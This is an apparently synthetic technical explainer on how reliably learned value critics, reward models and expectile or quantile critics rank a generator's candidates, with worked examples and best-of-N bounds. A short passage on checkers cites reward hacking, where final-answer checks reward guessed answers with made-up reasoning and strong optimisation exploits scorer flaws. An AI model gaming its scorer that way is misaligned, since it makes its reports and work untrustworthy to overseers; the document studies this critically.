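# How reliable learned value critics are when they rank a generator's outputs

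## What a value critic is and how it is used to choose among candidates

A value critic is a trained model that predicts, as a single number, how well things will turn out from a given point onward, such as when a robot arm is about to move or a solution to a mathematics problem is half written. Critics come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, where they help with training. Engineers also use them to choose among candidates. A generator, such as a language model or a model that proposes robot movements, produces several candidates for the same situation. The critic scores each one, and the system keeps the candidate with the highest score.

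Using a critic to choose among candidates works only as well as the critic ranks them. A critic may score all candidates too high, put them in the wrong order, or aim above the average because its designers trained it to (an optimistic target). These are easy to confuse because each can produce a high score, but only a wrong order leads directly to a bad choice.

### Return, state value and action value

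Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At step t the system is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t. The return is the sum of all rewards from that step on, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Because any single return is partly luck, a critic estimates the expected return, in one of two forms that *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when a given policy (the rule or model that picks the actions) continues from there. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from state s when the next action is a and the policy continues after that. Both values depend on the policy. A chess position that is worth a lot when a grandmaster is playing may be worth little when a beginner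 is. Similarly, a half-written proof may be worth less when a weak language model has to finish it than when a strong one does.

Choosing among actions requires either Q, or V plus knowledge of the state each action leads to. In robotics, that knowledge is often unavailable. For a language model, the state after a reasoning step is known because it is the old text plus the new step. V of the longer text therefore equals Q of the step, provided no reward or discount is applied in between.

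There are two basic ways to train a critic. Regression on observed returns, also known as Monte Carlo estimation, runs the policy to the end of the task, records the return and adjusts the critic to minimise

$$\big(V(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard result that the average of independent returns from a state converges to that state's value, V. With few returns, though, the average is noisy. Suppose a half-written solution succeeds half the time and the engineer lets the generator finish it 16 times. The measured success rate has a standard error of 0.125, so two steps whose true values differ by 0.1 will quite often be ranked in the wrong order.

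Bootstrapping replaces most of the observed return with the critic's own estimate for the next state, and minimises

$$\big(V(s_t) - [\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\,]\big)^2$$

where the square bracket counts as a fixed target during the update. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out the practical gain: the full return requires an entire episode, whereas the bracket is available after every step, so the critic can learn from incomplete attempts. The price is that errors travel. If the critic overrates s_{t+1}, the inflated figure enters the target for s_t, and from there the targets for the states before it.

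### Reward models, process reward models and checkers

Several other tools also give a candidate a number, and the literature uses their names loosely.

A reward model scores a finished output. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* details the most common version, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to all scores does not change it. A score of 3.1 therefore means little by itself. It is not an expected return, and training does not make it comparable with a score on another prompt.

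An outcome reward model learns from answers labeled correct or incorrect. In the training Lambert describes, every token (word fragment) of an answer gets that answer's label. The model's output at the last token scores the finished answer. At an earlier token, it estimates how often text like this ends in a correct answer, which is very close to V. Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models from value functions partly by their data, because outcome reward models learn from fixed labels, whereas value functions learn from the current policy's own attempts.

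A process reward model scores each reasoning step. Whether it is a value critic depends on its labels, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Some labels, such as the human judgements in PRM800K, record whether the step itself is correct. Others record the probability that the step will lead to a correct final answer. The two kinds of label can differ even in ordinary cases. Restating the problem is a correct step but doesn't make a correct answer more likely, and an error that the generator usually notices and repairs makes one only slightly less likely.

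A process reward model trained on the success rates of continuations is in effect a value critic. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as the probability that a given policy completes a partial solution correctly, and estimates it as the fraction of sampled continuations that succeed. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and no discount, that fraction is a Monte Carlo estimate of V. *FunPRM* (2026) applies the same method to computer code. *AgentPRM* (2025), which covers language models that act in several steps towards a goal, defines its process reward directly as Q(s,a).

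Such a label belongs to the generator that wrote the continuations. Write q₁ for the success probability of that generator and q₂ for that of the generator in actual use. Qiao and colleagues split the critic's error into two parts:

$$\text{score} - q_2 = (\text{score} - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

The difference q₁ − q₂ would remain even if the critic had learned its labels perfectly. To see the effect, researchers trained a scorer on an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, then had a weaker 2-billion-parameter model finish each partial solution 16 times. The scores were too high on average on geometry problems like those used in training, and the excess was larger on MathVision, an unfamiliar problem set.

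An exact checker is a program with fixed rules that runs unit tests on code or compares a final answer with the known one. It predicts nothing, so it has no prediction error. But it needs an accessible answer or specification, and many checkers give a verdict only at the end, as Liu and colleagues note. A checker can also be too narrow. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that checking only the final answer gives a guess with made-up reasoning the same mark as a rigorous derivation. Critics are used for cases a checker cannot handle: unfinished work, questions without a reference answer, and movements whose consequences have not yet happened.

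### How hard the selection pushes

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a system pushes its outputs towards high scores. The mildest common form is best-of-N, which samples N candidates from the generator, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The generator does not change, and the result is always something it proposed on its own.

It is possible to say how far best-of-N moves the distribution of outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average, over the outputs that best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of how much more likely the selection has made them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

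$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

with natural logarithms. For N = 4 the bound is 0.64, for N = 16 it is 1.84 and for N = 64 it is 3.17. The formula is easy to derive when all outputs are different. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given output. For one random sample u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples its density is N·u^(N−1), and the average of the logarithm of that density is exactly log N − (N−1)/N.

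Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as an equality, can be far from the true KL. In their coin-flip example, a generator has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many samples one draws. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the pool rarely contains duplicates, which is normal for long texts but much less so for short answers.

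The bound does not depend on the critic's quality, and with the same N, a useless scoring rule moves the distribution as far as an excellent one. But *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the benefit of the method depends critically on the quality of the scorer. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure) reports that the gain in score grows at most with the square root of the KL, as long as extreme scores are rare enough among the generator's ordinary outputs. Going from 4 candidates to 64 then a little more than doubles the upper limit on the gain.

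Step-by-step search applies the critic before a solution is finished. The system proposes several next steps, scores the partial solutions, continues from the best and repeats, so each round is a small best-of-N. With ten steps and four candidates per step, the generator writes about as much text as for four complete solutions, but the KL bounds of the ten rounds sum to 6.4, compared with 0.64 for choosing once among four finished answers. Beirami and colleagues extend their bound to this blockwise selection and report that it generally reaches a similar trade-off between score and KL with an N ten times smaller.

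Gradient guidance goes further because it doesn't depend on the generator producing a good candidate on its own. Some robot controllers generate an action by starting from random noise and correcting it in many small steps. Guidance adds a push to each correction in the direction that raises the critic's score fastest. The shift is limited by the strength of the push rather than the number of samples, so guidance may produce an action that the generator alone would almost never produce.

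The strongest form of selection is to train the generator on the critic's scores. Over thousands of updates, high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely on every future prompt. Developers usually subtract a penalty, again measured in KL, for drifting from the original generator. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation of this sort pushes the generator towards outputs that the scorer's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

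This order of strength is only a rule of thumb, because a short training run with a heavy penalty can change the outputs less than best-of-64 does.

### Regret, and three ways for scores to be wrong

The loss from a bad choice is called regret, which is the true value of the best candidate in the pool minus the true value of the one chosen. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) computes regret on frozen pools, so that every critic under test chooses from the same candidates. Because regret compares the chosen candidate only with others in the pool, a critic is not penalized for a weak generator.

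Suppose a language model has written five partial solutions, A to E. The true value of each is the probability that it will be correct once finished. The last three columns show scores from three imaginary critics.

| Candidate | True value | Every score 0.16 too high | Random error | One overrated candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
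| C | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Chosen | | A | B | E |
| Regret | | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Adding 0.16 to every score does not change which candidate the critic ranks first. Singh notes that best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so no rescaling that preserves the order can alter the result. Such a rescaling therefore cannot repair a bad ranking either. The inflation does matter for other purposes, for instance if the system should give up whenever the best score is below 0.5. Even for ranking, it is harmless only if it is the same for all candidates in the pool. The inflation that Qiao and colleagues measured may not be uniform, because a strong generator may correctly complete some unpromising partial solutions that a weak one cannot, and the scores of those partial solutions will be the most inflated.

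With random error, the five scores are right on average, but B overtakes A. The loss is small because errors of this size can only swap candidates of similar value. B's winning score of 0.76 is also higher than its true value of 0.70. This inflation, which comes from picking the highest of several noisy estimates, is called maximisation bias.

A critic's average error is a poor guide to whether it can choose well. The critic that overrates one candidate scores four others exactly right. Its average error is +0.16, the same as that of the critic whose scores were all too high, yet it picks the worst solution in the pool. Choosing at random would have given an average regret of 0.29.

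A larger pool makes this last fault more dangerous. Let p be the probability that a single sample is a poor candidate whose score beats all the alternatives. In Singh's counting argument, a pool of N samples contains at least one such candidate with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 per cent, this happens in about 4 per cent of pools of 4, 15 per cent of pools of 16 and 47 per cent of pools of 64.

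Overrated candidates often lie outside the critic's support, the region of states and actions covered by its training data, where its scores are extrapolations. Singh built a small two-dimensional problem to observe this. Each action is a movement in the plane, and its true value depends only on how close to the goal it lands. The training actions and the best action for every goal all lay inside a disk, but 71 per cent of the candidates fell outside it. With pools of 256 candidates, a critic trained by bootstrapping almost never chose an action outside the disk, and its average regret was 0.08. Another critic, trained only to distinguish goals that tend to follow an action from unrelated goals, chose an action outside the disk 94 per cent of the time. Its average regret was 0.98, compared with 0.57 for a random pick.

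## Choosing what the critic estimates: means, expectiles and quantiles

The training loss determines what a critic estimates. Both basic ways of training a critic use squared error, which trains it to estimate the average return. Many recent critics instead use an asymmetric loss, which gives an estimate above the average. They do this because the data often mix skilled and clumsy behaviour, and an average over both is a poor guide to what a competent system could achieve from the same point. But a return can be high because the action was good or because the system was lucky, and an asymmetric loss raises the score in both cases unless the training procedure removes the effect of luck.

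### Two lopsided losses

Let X be a random return and m the critic's estimate of it. The expectile of X at level τ, a number between 0 and 1, is the m that minimises the average of

$$L_\tau(X-m) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(X<m)\big|\,(X-m)^2$$

where **1**(X<m) equals 1 if the return falls below the estimate and 0 otherwise. This is squared error with two weights: τ for returns above the estimate and 1 − τ for returns below it. At level 0.5 the weights are equal and the expectile is the ordinary mean. At level 0.9 an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best estimate moves up.

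Setting the derivative to zero gives a first-order condition, which Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, describe as a balance between upward and downward deviations:

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-m)_+\big] = (1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m-X)_+\big]$$

The subscript + means that negative differences count as zero. At τ = 0.9, the average amount by which returns fall short of the expectile is nine times the average amount by which they exceed it. The expectile approaches the highest possible return as τ approaches 1, and the lowest as τ approaches 0.

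The quantile loss, also known as the pinball or check loss, uses the same two weights on the plain distance instead of its square:

$$\rho_\tau(X-q) = (X-q)\,\big(\tau - \mathbf{1}(X<q)\big)$$

Each return above q now pulls the estimate up with force τ, and each return below q pulls it down with force 1 − τ, however far away it is. The forces balance when a share τ of the returns lies below q. A quantile therefore depends only on how many returns lie on each side, whereas an expectile also depends on how far away they are. If the best tenth of all returns doubled, the 0.8-quantile would not change, but the 0.8-expectile would rise.

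### A certain return against a gamble

Suppose a critic has to choose between two options. Option A always returns 0.6. Option B returns 1 with probability p = 0.3 and otherwise 0, so its mean is 0.3 and A is clearly better on average. Because A has only one outcome, its expectile and its quantile are 0.6 at every level. For B, the first-order condition becomes τp(1 − m) = (1 − τ)(1 − p)m, which gives

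$$m = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + (1-\tau)(1-p)}$$

| Level τ | Option A | B's expectile | B's quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1 |

The ranking reverses at a level of about 0.78 with expectiles and at 0.7 with quantiles. The quantile threshold is the probability that B returns 0, and B's score jumps from 0 to 1 there.

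A critic that gives B a score of 0.79 at level 0.9 has learned its target perfectly, so more data would not change the score. But the target is optimistic by design, and here it wrongly ranks B above A. Each time the system chooses B over A, it loses 0.3 on average.

It does not always do so. The formula for B can be rewritten in terms of odds:

$$\frac{m}{1-m} = \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

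If the only possible outcomes are "correct" and "incorrect", and the critic learns directly from those final outcomes, an expectile inflates the scores but ranks the candidates as the mean would. The 0.9-expectile, for example, multiplies every candidate's odds of success by nine. A quantile ranks them much worse. The 0.8-quantile is 1 for every candidate whose success probability exceeds 0.2, so the critic cannot distinguish a candidate that succeeds a quarter of the time from one that almost always does.

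Bootstrapping can make an expectile critic misrank candidates even when each one either succeeds or fails outright. Take a candidate that succeeds only if three fair coin flips, one per step, all go well. Its true value is 0.125. At level 0.9, the critic values the state before the last flip at 0.9. It then uses that 0.9 as the value of winning the second flip, which gives 0.81 before the second flip and, by the same calculation, 0.73 before the first. Another candidate, which depends on a single event with probability 0.2, scores 0.69, so the critic ranks it lower although it is more likely to succeed. Had the critic learned directly from final outcomes, the three-flip candidate would have scored 0.56 and ranked below the other. Panahi and colleagues prove more generally that an expectile critic, unlike one that estimates the mean, converges to a value that depends on how many steps each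 target spans.

### How implicit Q-learning separates good actions from good luck

Implicit Q-learning made the expectile loss popular in reinforcement learning. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed it for offline learning, where a system has a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. The usual training target for Q is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

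where s′ is the next state. The maximum runs over all actions, including ones that nobody ever tried in s′. Q can be badly wrong for those, no data will correct it, and the maximum picks out the errors that are too high. Kostrikov and colleagues wanted the value of the best action that the data do contain, without ever evaluating another one.

Their starting point was to fit Q to r + γQ(s′,a′) for actions a′ from the dataset, using an upper expectile in place of the mean. They rejected this version because some of the variation in the target comes from the environment. A high target may mean that a good action exists, or only that a "lucky" sample happened to land in a good state. Their solution uses two networks with different losses:

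1. V learns an upper expectile of Q over the actions in the data, by minimising the average of L_τ(Q(s,a) − V(s)).
2. Q learns by ordinary squared error, minimising the average of (r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))².

Training alternates between the two. In practice V learns from the lower of two separately trained Q networks, which counteracts overestimation.

Suppose A and B from the example are two actions available in the same state, and the dataset contains each equally often. B's returns are a mixture of ones and zeros, and training Q with squared error brings its estimate for B to their mean, 0.3. For A, Q learns 0.6. V then takes an expectile of these two estimates, which at level 0.9 is 0.57. B's occasional return of 1 doesn't enter the expectile loss directly because Q has already averaged it with the zeros. If V instead learned directly from the returns, with the same loss and data, it would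 converge to 0.75, which is higher than the value of either action.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, in general, V rises with the level τ, never exceeds the value of the best action within the data's support, and converges to that value as τ approaches 1. The proof assumes that both networks fit their targets exactly. They also tested the method in a small U-shaped maze where a quarter of all moves sent the system to a random state. Only one of the 100 recorded attempts followed the best route. At τ = 0.95 the learned values closely matched the true optimal ones, while a method that estimated the value of the average recorded behaviour gave values that fell too quickly with distance from the goal.

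Implicit Q-learning is still optimistic about later choices, because it estimates what an action is worth if good actions follow it. That estimate may be right for a system that also chooses carefully at every later step, but it is too high if the unaided generator will finish the work. This optimism can also change the ranking. Suppose one reasoning step leads to a point where a tenth of the generator's continuations succeed, and another leads to a guaranteed value of 0.6. If the generator finishes the work, the steps are worth 0.1 and 0.6. Implicit Q-learning gives the first step 0.5 at expectile level 0.9, but 0.68 at level 0.95, which ranks it above the second. For a language model reasoning on its own, this optimism is the main issue, because nearly all the randomness comes from the model's own choices.

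The assumption of good later choices also makes the method useful. In the Ant Maze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, and the datasets contain few or no good complete routes, so a method has to join pieces of different attempts. The average value of a junction is low if most recorded attempts wandered off from there, even if one continued towards the goal. An upper expectile still reflects that good continuation. Implicit Q-learning scored 378 in total on six of these tasks, compared with 125 for a method that makes only one improvement on the average recorded behaviour. On locomotion tasks, where many recordings were already close to optimal, the two scored nearly the same (692 and 685).

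Kostrikov and colleagues used an expectile level of 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for locomotion. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) varied the design choices in implicit Q-learning one at a time and found that a high expectile level cut the total return by 16.2 per cent.

### Critics that let luck back in

The protection comes from a separate Q network that averages over random outcomes. Several later methods omit this network, usually because it needs information their data lack or because a single network is simpler.

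*ROVE* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to put bread into a toaster and erase a whiteboard. The robot acts on its own until a person sees it about to fail and takes over by remote control. These takeovers are clumsy, because even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back while they adjust to the robot's position. A critic trained on average returns would therefore undervalue states from which a good recovery is possible. *ROVE* addresses this with what it calls optimistic value estimation. It forms a target Y_t from the rewards of the next H steps plus the critic's own estimate at the end of them, and fits V directly to that target with the expectile loss:

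$$Y_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{t+H-1} + \gamma^H V(s_{t+H}), \qquad \text{loss} = L_\tau\big(Y_t - V(s_t)\big)$$

There is no intermediate Q network, so if the same movement sometimes drops the bread and sometimes doesn't, the loss gives more weight to the successful attempts. Since the critic receives only a camera image and the instruction, anything the image cannot show, such as how firmly the hand is gripping, has the same effect as luck. *ROVE* points out that the critic stays within the recorded data, but this protects it only from unseen actions, not from lucky outcomes.

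*ROVE* doesn't establish how much this inflates the scores, since it compares value curves by example and reports no bias against actual returns. On one held-out recording, the optimistic critic's values fell while the robot was failing to erase the board and rose when it recovered, whereas a critic trained to predict the average full return gave a noisier curve. But only the optimistic critic bootstraps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the expectile. The clearer signs of failure may also come partly from the loss itself. *ROVE* labels a movement by its advantage, which is the target minus V. At expectile levels above 0.5, the first-order condition makes the average advantage on the training data negative, so even ordinary movements tend to look like steps backwards. Over three rounds of training, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard and from 56.7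 to 86.7 per cent on the toaster, but these results are for the whole system, which also received new data in every round.

Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, leave out Q for another reason. They want to learn from recordings that show states but no actions, such as videos. For a goal g, their critic minimises the average of

$$L_\tau\big(r(s,g) + \gamma V(s',g) - V(s,g)\big)$$

over observed pairs of successive states. Without action labels, a Q network would have nothing to learn from. Park and colleagues state the consequence themselves: the method is unbiased when each action has a fixed result, but may overestimate values in a stochastic environment, because state recordings alone cannot show whether a good outcome came from a good action or from chance. The method in effect treats all randomness as something the system can control. In the example with A and B, unlabelled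 data would produce the inflated value of 0.75.

*Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (Luo and Delage, 2026) deliberately defines Q as an expectile over what the environment might do next, then takes an ordinary average over the policy's actions. Implicit Q-learning does the reverse, averaging over the environment and taking an expectile over actions. Luo and Delage aim for caution, so they use levels below 0.5, which give extra weight to bad luck. Their mathematics implies that a critic that applies a level above 0.5 directly to targets that depend on what the environment does next becomes risk-seeking and will prefer gambles to safer options with a higher average.

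### Noise in Q and too few actions per state

Even when Q averages over chance, its estimates contain errors. V takes an expectile over these estimates rather than the true values, so the errors can inflate V, just as they cause maximisation bias. Suppose that all actions in a state are worth exactly 0.5, and that the errors in Q are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. V is then about 0.53 at level 0.7 and about 0.59 at level 0.9, when it should be 0.5.

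*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (Omura, Ota and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurements. It adds the expectile loss to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots, and compares the critic's estimates with the returns the robots went on to obtain. The critic overestimated returns more at higher expectile levels. This critic applies the expectile directly to r + γQ(s′,a′), so the measured bias comes from both noise in Q and any luck in the environment. The scores below are averages over ten locomotion tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000.

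| Expectile level | Average final score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (standard algorithm) | 658 |
| 0.6 | 714 |
| 0.7 | 731 |
| 0.8 | 683 |
| 0.9 | 588 |
| 0.95 | 365 |
| Lowered gradually from 0.9 to 0.5 | 746 |

Moderate optimism helped, but strong optimism did a lot of damage. Omura and colleagues also studied the bias in a tiny problem with controlled noise. When they added random errors to Q before taking a maximum, the estimates settled above the true optimum, and the excess grew with the size of the errors. The excess shrank when the available actions differed clearly in value, because noise then rarely changes which one looks best. A candidate that leads to a state with many equally good options will therefore be overestimated more than one that leads to a state with a single obvious move, so the bias does not cancel out when candidates are ranked against each other.

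Omura and colleagues also tested whether the separate V network in implicit Q-learning is worth having. They made a hopping-robot task unpredictable by adding noise to the robot's actions. With the level fixed at 0.7, the version without V lost more performance than the version with V as the noise increased, as expected from the argument about luck, but it still scored higher at every noise level. They attribute this to errors in the additional network. The test covers one task and measures the trained robot's performance, not how well the critic ranks a given set of actions. But it does show that using a V network to protect against luck can do more harm than good when the environment is only moderately random.

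Small errors do the most harm when candidates are close in value. Park and colleagues calculate this for a system on a line that can step left or right and has to reach a goal T steps away. The critic's errors are proportional to the distance, with relative size σ. The probability that it ranks the wrong step first is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{T^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With errors of 10 per cent, the critic gets 8 per cent of the choices wrong when the goal is 10 steps away and 39 per cent when it is 50 steps away. A wrong step costs only two moves, and that small difference disappears in the error of a large total. Park and colleagues therefore use the same critic twice: first to choose an intermediate goal several steps ahead, and then to choose the next step towards it. With a goal 50 steps away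 and intermediate goals 7 steps ahead, their bound on the error is about 5 per cent. Intermediate goals differ more in value than single steps do, so a critic of the same quality ranks them more reliably.

Implicit Q-learning also needs several actions per state, which real data rarely provide. A robot, for example, almost never records exactly the same state twice. If V were flexible enough to fit each state separately, it would take the expectile of a single Q value, which equals that value at every expectile level. The optimism would disappear, and the method would only evaluate the recorded behaviour. In practice the network smooths over similar states, which lets it compare actions across them. However, an action can then look better only because its recording began from a slightly better state.

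A Q network that is too flexible causes the opposite problem. Suppose the data contain option B once in each of ten similar states, with three successes and seven failures. A smooth Q network learns 0.3 for all ten states, but one that memorises the outcomes learns 1 for the three successes and 0 for the seven failures. A smoother V network then takes an expectile over those values and arrives at 0.79. Lucky outcomes have again inflated the estimate, even though the losses are exactly those of implicit Q-learning. The proof by Kostrikov and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that Q has learned the true average.

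### When an optimistic target helps learning

The gain from moderate levels in the experiments of Omura and colleagues comes partly from exploration. A robot that overestimates the value of some actions tries them, and the results correct the estimate. Shortly after training began, the randomness of the robots' behaviour (measured as entropy) was 6.8 at level 0.5, 7.4 at 0.7 and 8.3 at 0.9. Later in training, when the behaviour has mostly settled, overestimation only adds error, so Omura and colleagues lower the level steadily to 0.5. The measured bias ends up about as small as in the standard algorithm. A schedule that kept the level high for longer scored 695 instead of 746.

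This benefit depends on the correction. A critic that is no longer being trained and only ranks candidates doesn't learn from its choices, so it will select a type of candidate it overrates every time one appears in the pool.

An upper expectile can also offset a bias toward estimates that are too low. Panahi and colleagues wanted to shrink the store of past experience that a learning system trains on, which usually holds a million steps. They keep only the endpoints of longer stretches and the total reward collected in between. Those rewards come from earlier, less skilled versions of the system, so they understate what the current version would achieve over the same stretch. The expectile loss raises the estimate by giving more weight to the better stretches. With 10 to 50 times less storage, the method matched the standard one on a simulated pinball task and twelve Atari games, and removing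 the expectile loss made it worse. Panahi and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy when every action has a fixed result, so that no stretch can do well through luck.

### Extreme Q-learning and Quantile Q-learning

Extreme Q-learning, a method from 2023, arrives at an optimistic V by another route. It assumes that the errors in Q follow a Gumbel distribution, the bell-shaped but lopsided distribution that often describes the largest of many random numbers. This is plausible because critics trained with a maximum keep selecting the largest of many noisy estimates. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Q-Learning*, describe its loss for V, which is the average over the data of

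$$\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right) - \frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta} - 1$$

The temperature β sets the degree of optimism, much as τ does for an expectile. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{a}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

with the average taken over the actions in the data. A large β brings V close to the mean of Q, and a β near zero brings it close to the maximum. For actions worth 0.6 and 0.3 in equal numbers, V is 0.46 at β = 1 and 0.54 at β = 0.1. Like implicit Q-learning, the method learns Q by squared error, so an exact version would not reward luck.

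The exponential term in the loss is a weakness because it lets a single overestimated action dominate an update. With β = 0.1, an action whose Q is 0.5 above V adds 142 to the loss, while one whose Q is 0.5 below V adds 4. Gao and colleagues found that training could become unstable and that the best β varied a lot between datasets. Omura and colleagues tested Extreme Q-learning on ten locomotion tasks in which the agent learns by trial rather than from a fixed dataset. Even with the best of three temperatures, it scored 564, compared with 658 for the standard algorithm.

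Quantile Q-learning keeps the Gumbel assumption and removes the exponential loss. If the assumption holds, V is the quantile of Q at level 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, over the actions in the data. Gao and colleagues learn this quantile with the pinball loss, along with a second one at a level of about 0.83, which represents the expected value of the best action. The distance between the two quantiles gives the temperature for each state, so nobody has to tune it by hand. The temperature is higher in states where the actions' values are more widely spread.

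These quantiles are taken over actions, not returns, so option B enters with its average of 0.3 even though it sometimes returns 1. The method also deliberately sets its Q below the optimal value, by the distance between the two quantiles. That distance depends only on the state, so it doesn't change the order of actions within a state. Gao and colleagues report that one group of settings matched or beat methods tuned separately for each dataset. That is good evidence that the method is easier to use, but the scores measure how well trained policies perform, not whether the estimated values are accurate. The levels 0.63 and 0.83 have their special meaning only to the extent that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution.

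### Scoring actions that the data do not contain

Implicit Q-learning never evaluates an unseen action during training. It then derives a policy from the finished critic by imitating only recorded actions. It weights each action by the exponential of β(Q − V), where β is a positive constant, so actions whose Q exceeds V get more weight.

Using the same critic for best-of-N removes this safeguard, because the critic now has to score new actions from the generator. No term in the training losses has kept those scores down, and a low training error provides no information about them. Many of those actions may lie outside the critic's support, as they did in Singh's two-dimensional problem. Implicit Q-learning avoids unseen actions during training, which stops errors on them from spreading, but those errors are still present when the critic ranks the generator's outputs.

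Panahi and colleagues show how quickly estimates go wrong at points that training never updates. They recorded 1,000 steps of a pinball-playing system and trained critics on about a tenth of them. One critic learned from isolated single steps, so each target used its estimate for a later state and action that was not a starting point in the reduced data. Another learned from ten-step stretches in which the end of one was the beginning of the next, so training updated every estimate that it used as a target. Both critics relied on the same later states and actions. The second critic's estimates became accurate when measured against actual returns, while the first critic's diverged. The same policy chose the actions throughout, so a lack of direct training at those points was enough to cause the failure, even without a generator that behaves differently from the data.

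Gao and colleagues' Quantile Q-learning trains V on actions from the current policy as well as recorded actions, because learning only from recorded actions can be too conservative. Some of the policy's actions are new, and Q may be too high for actions without data, so the method lowers the two quantile levels for policy actions from about 0.63 and 0.83 to 0.43 and 0.63. This gives V some protection from inflated estimates, but it does not lower Q for a new action, and best-of-N compares Q values. Methods that do lower Q for new actions, including some that use expectiles below 0.5 for pessimism, have to change the critic's training more directly.

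### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Quantiles also have a use unrelated to optimism. A distributional critic estimates the distribution of an action's returns instead of a single number. QR-DQN (2018) represents this distribution by M numbers called atoms. The pinball loss trains atom m to estimate the quantile of the return at level (2m − 1)/(2M). With ten atoms, the levels are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. For option B, the seven lowest atoms settle at 0 and the three highest at 1.

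The average of the atoms is 0.3, B's true mean. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* that the average of a distribution's quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1 equals its mean. A critic that averages all its atoms therefore estimates the same quantity as one trained with squared error, and has no built-in preference for gambles. The match is only approximate with few atoms. Four atoms would have levels of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and would put B's mean at 0.25. Kuang and colleagues avoid this error by giving the level to the network as an input, so it can produce any quantile. They also cite experiments in which averaging quantiles estimated the mean more accurately than ordinary training did, so a distributional critic can be useful even when only averages are needed.

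Ranking by a single upper atom, such as the one at level 0.85, instead favors the gamble, because that atom is 1 for option B and 0.6 for option A. Unlike the quantiles in Quantile Q-learning, these atoms are quantiles of the return, so they include every effect of luck.

The level can also lose its meaning if the critic has learned the distribution badly. *Value Forcing* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies critics that produce return distributions by flow matching, a technique that gradually turns random noise into samples. In earlier critics of this type, the distribution often collapsed to nearly a single value. An upper quantile of a collapsed distribution is almost the same as its mean, so setting the level to 0.9 adds almost no optimism. Zheng and colleagues train the critic at every stage between noise and finished sample. This made the estimated distributions more accurate,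 and their policies gained most where data were scarce. One version adds expectile weights, and as the level rises, its estimate approaches the best value among the recorded actions, as in implicit Q-learning.

Distributional critics can also lower an estimate that is too high. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced truncated quantile critics (TQC), a method that trains five critics with 25 atoms each. To form a target, it sorts all 125 atoms for the next state and action, drops the highest (typically about 8 per cent), and uses the rest. If one critic greatly overestimates, most of the dropped atoms will be its own. The truncation applies only to the training target. The policy uses the average of all atoms when it chooses actions, because the critics have already learned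 from truncated targets and a second cut would lower the estimates twice.

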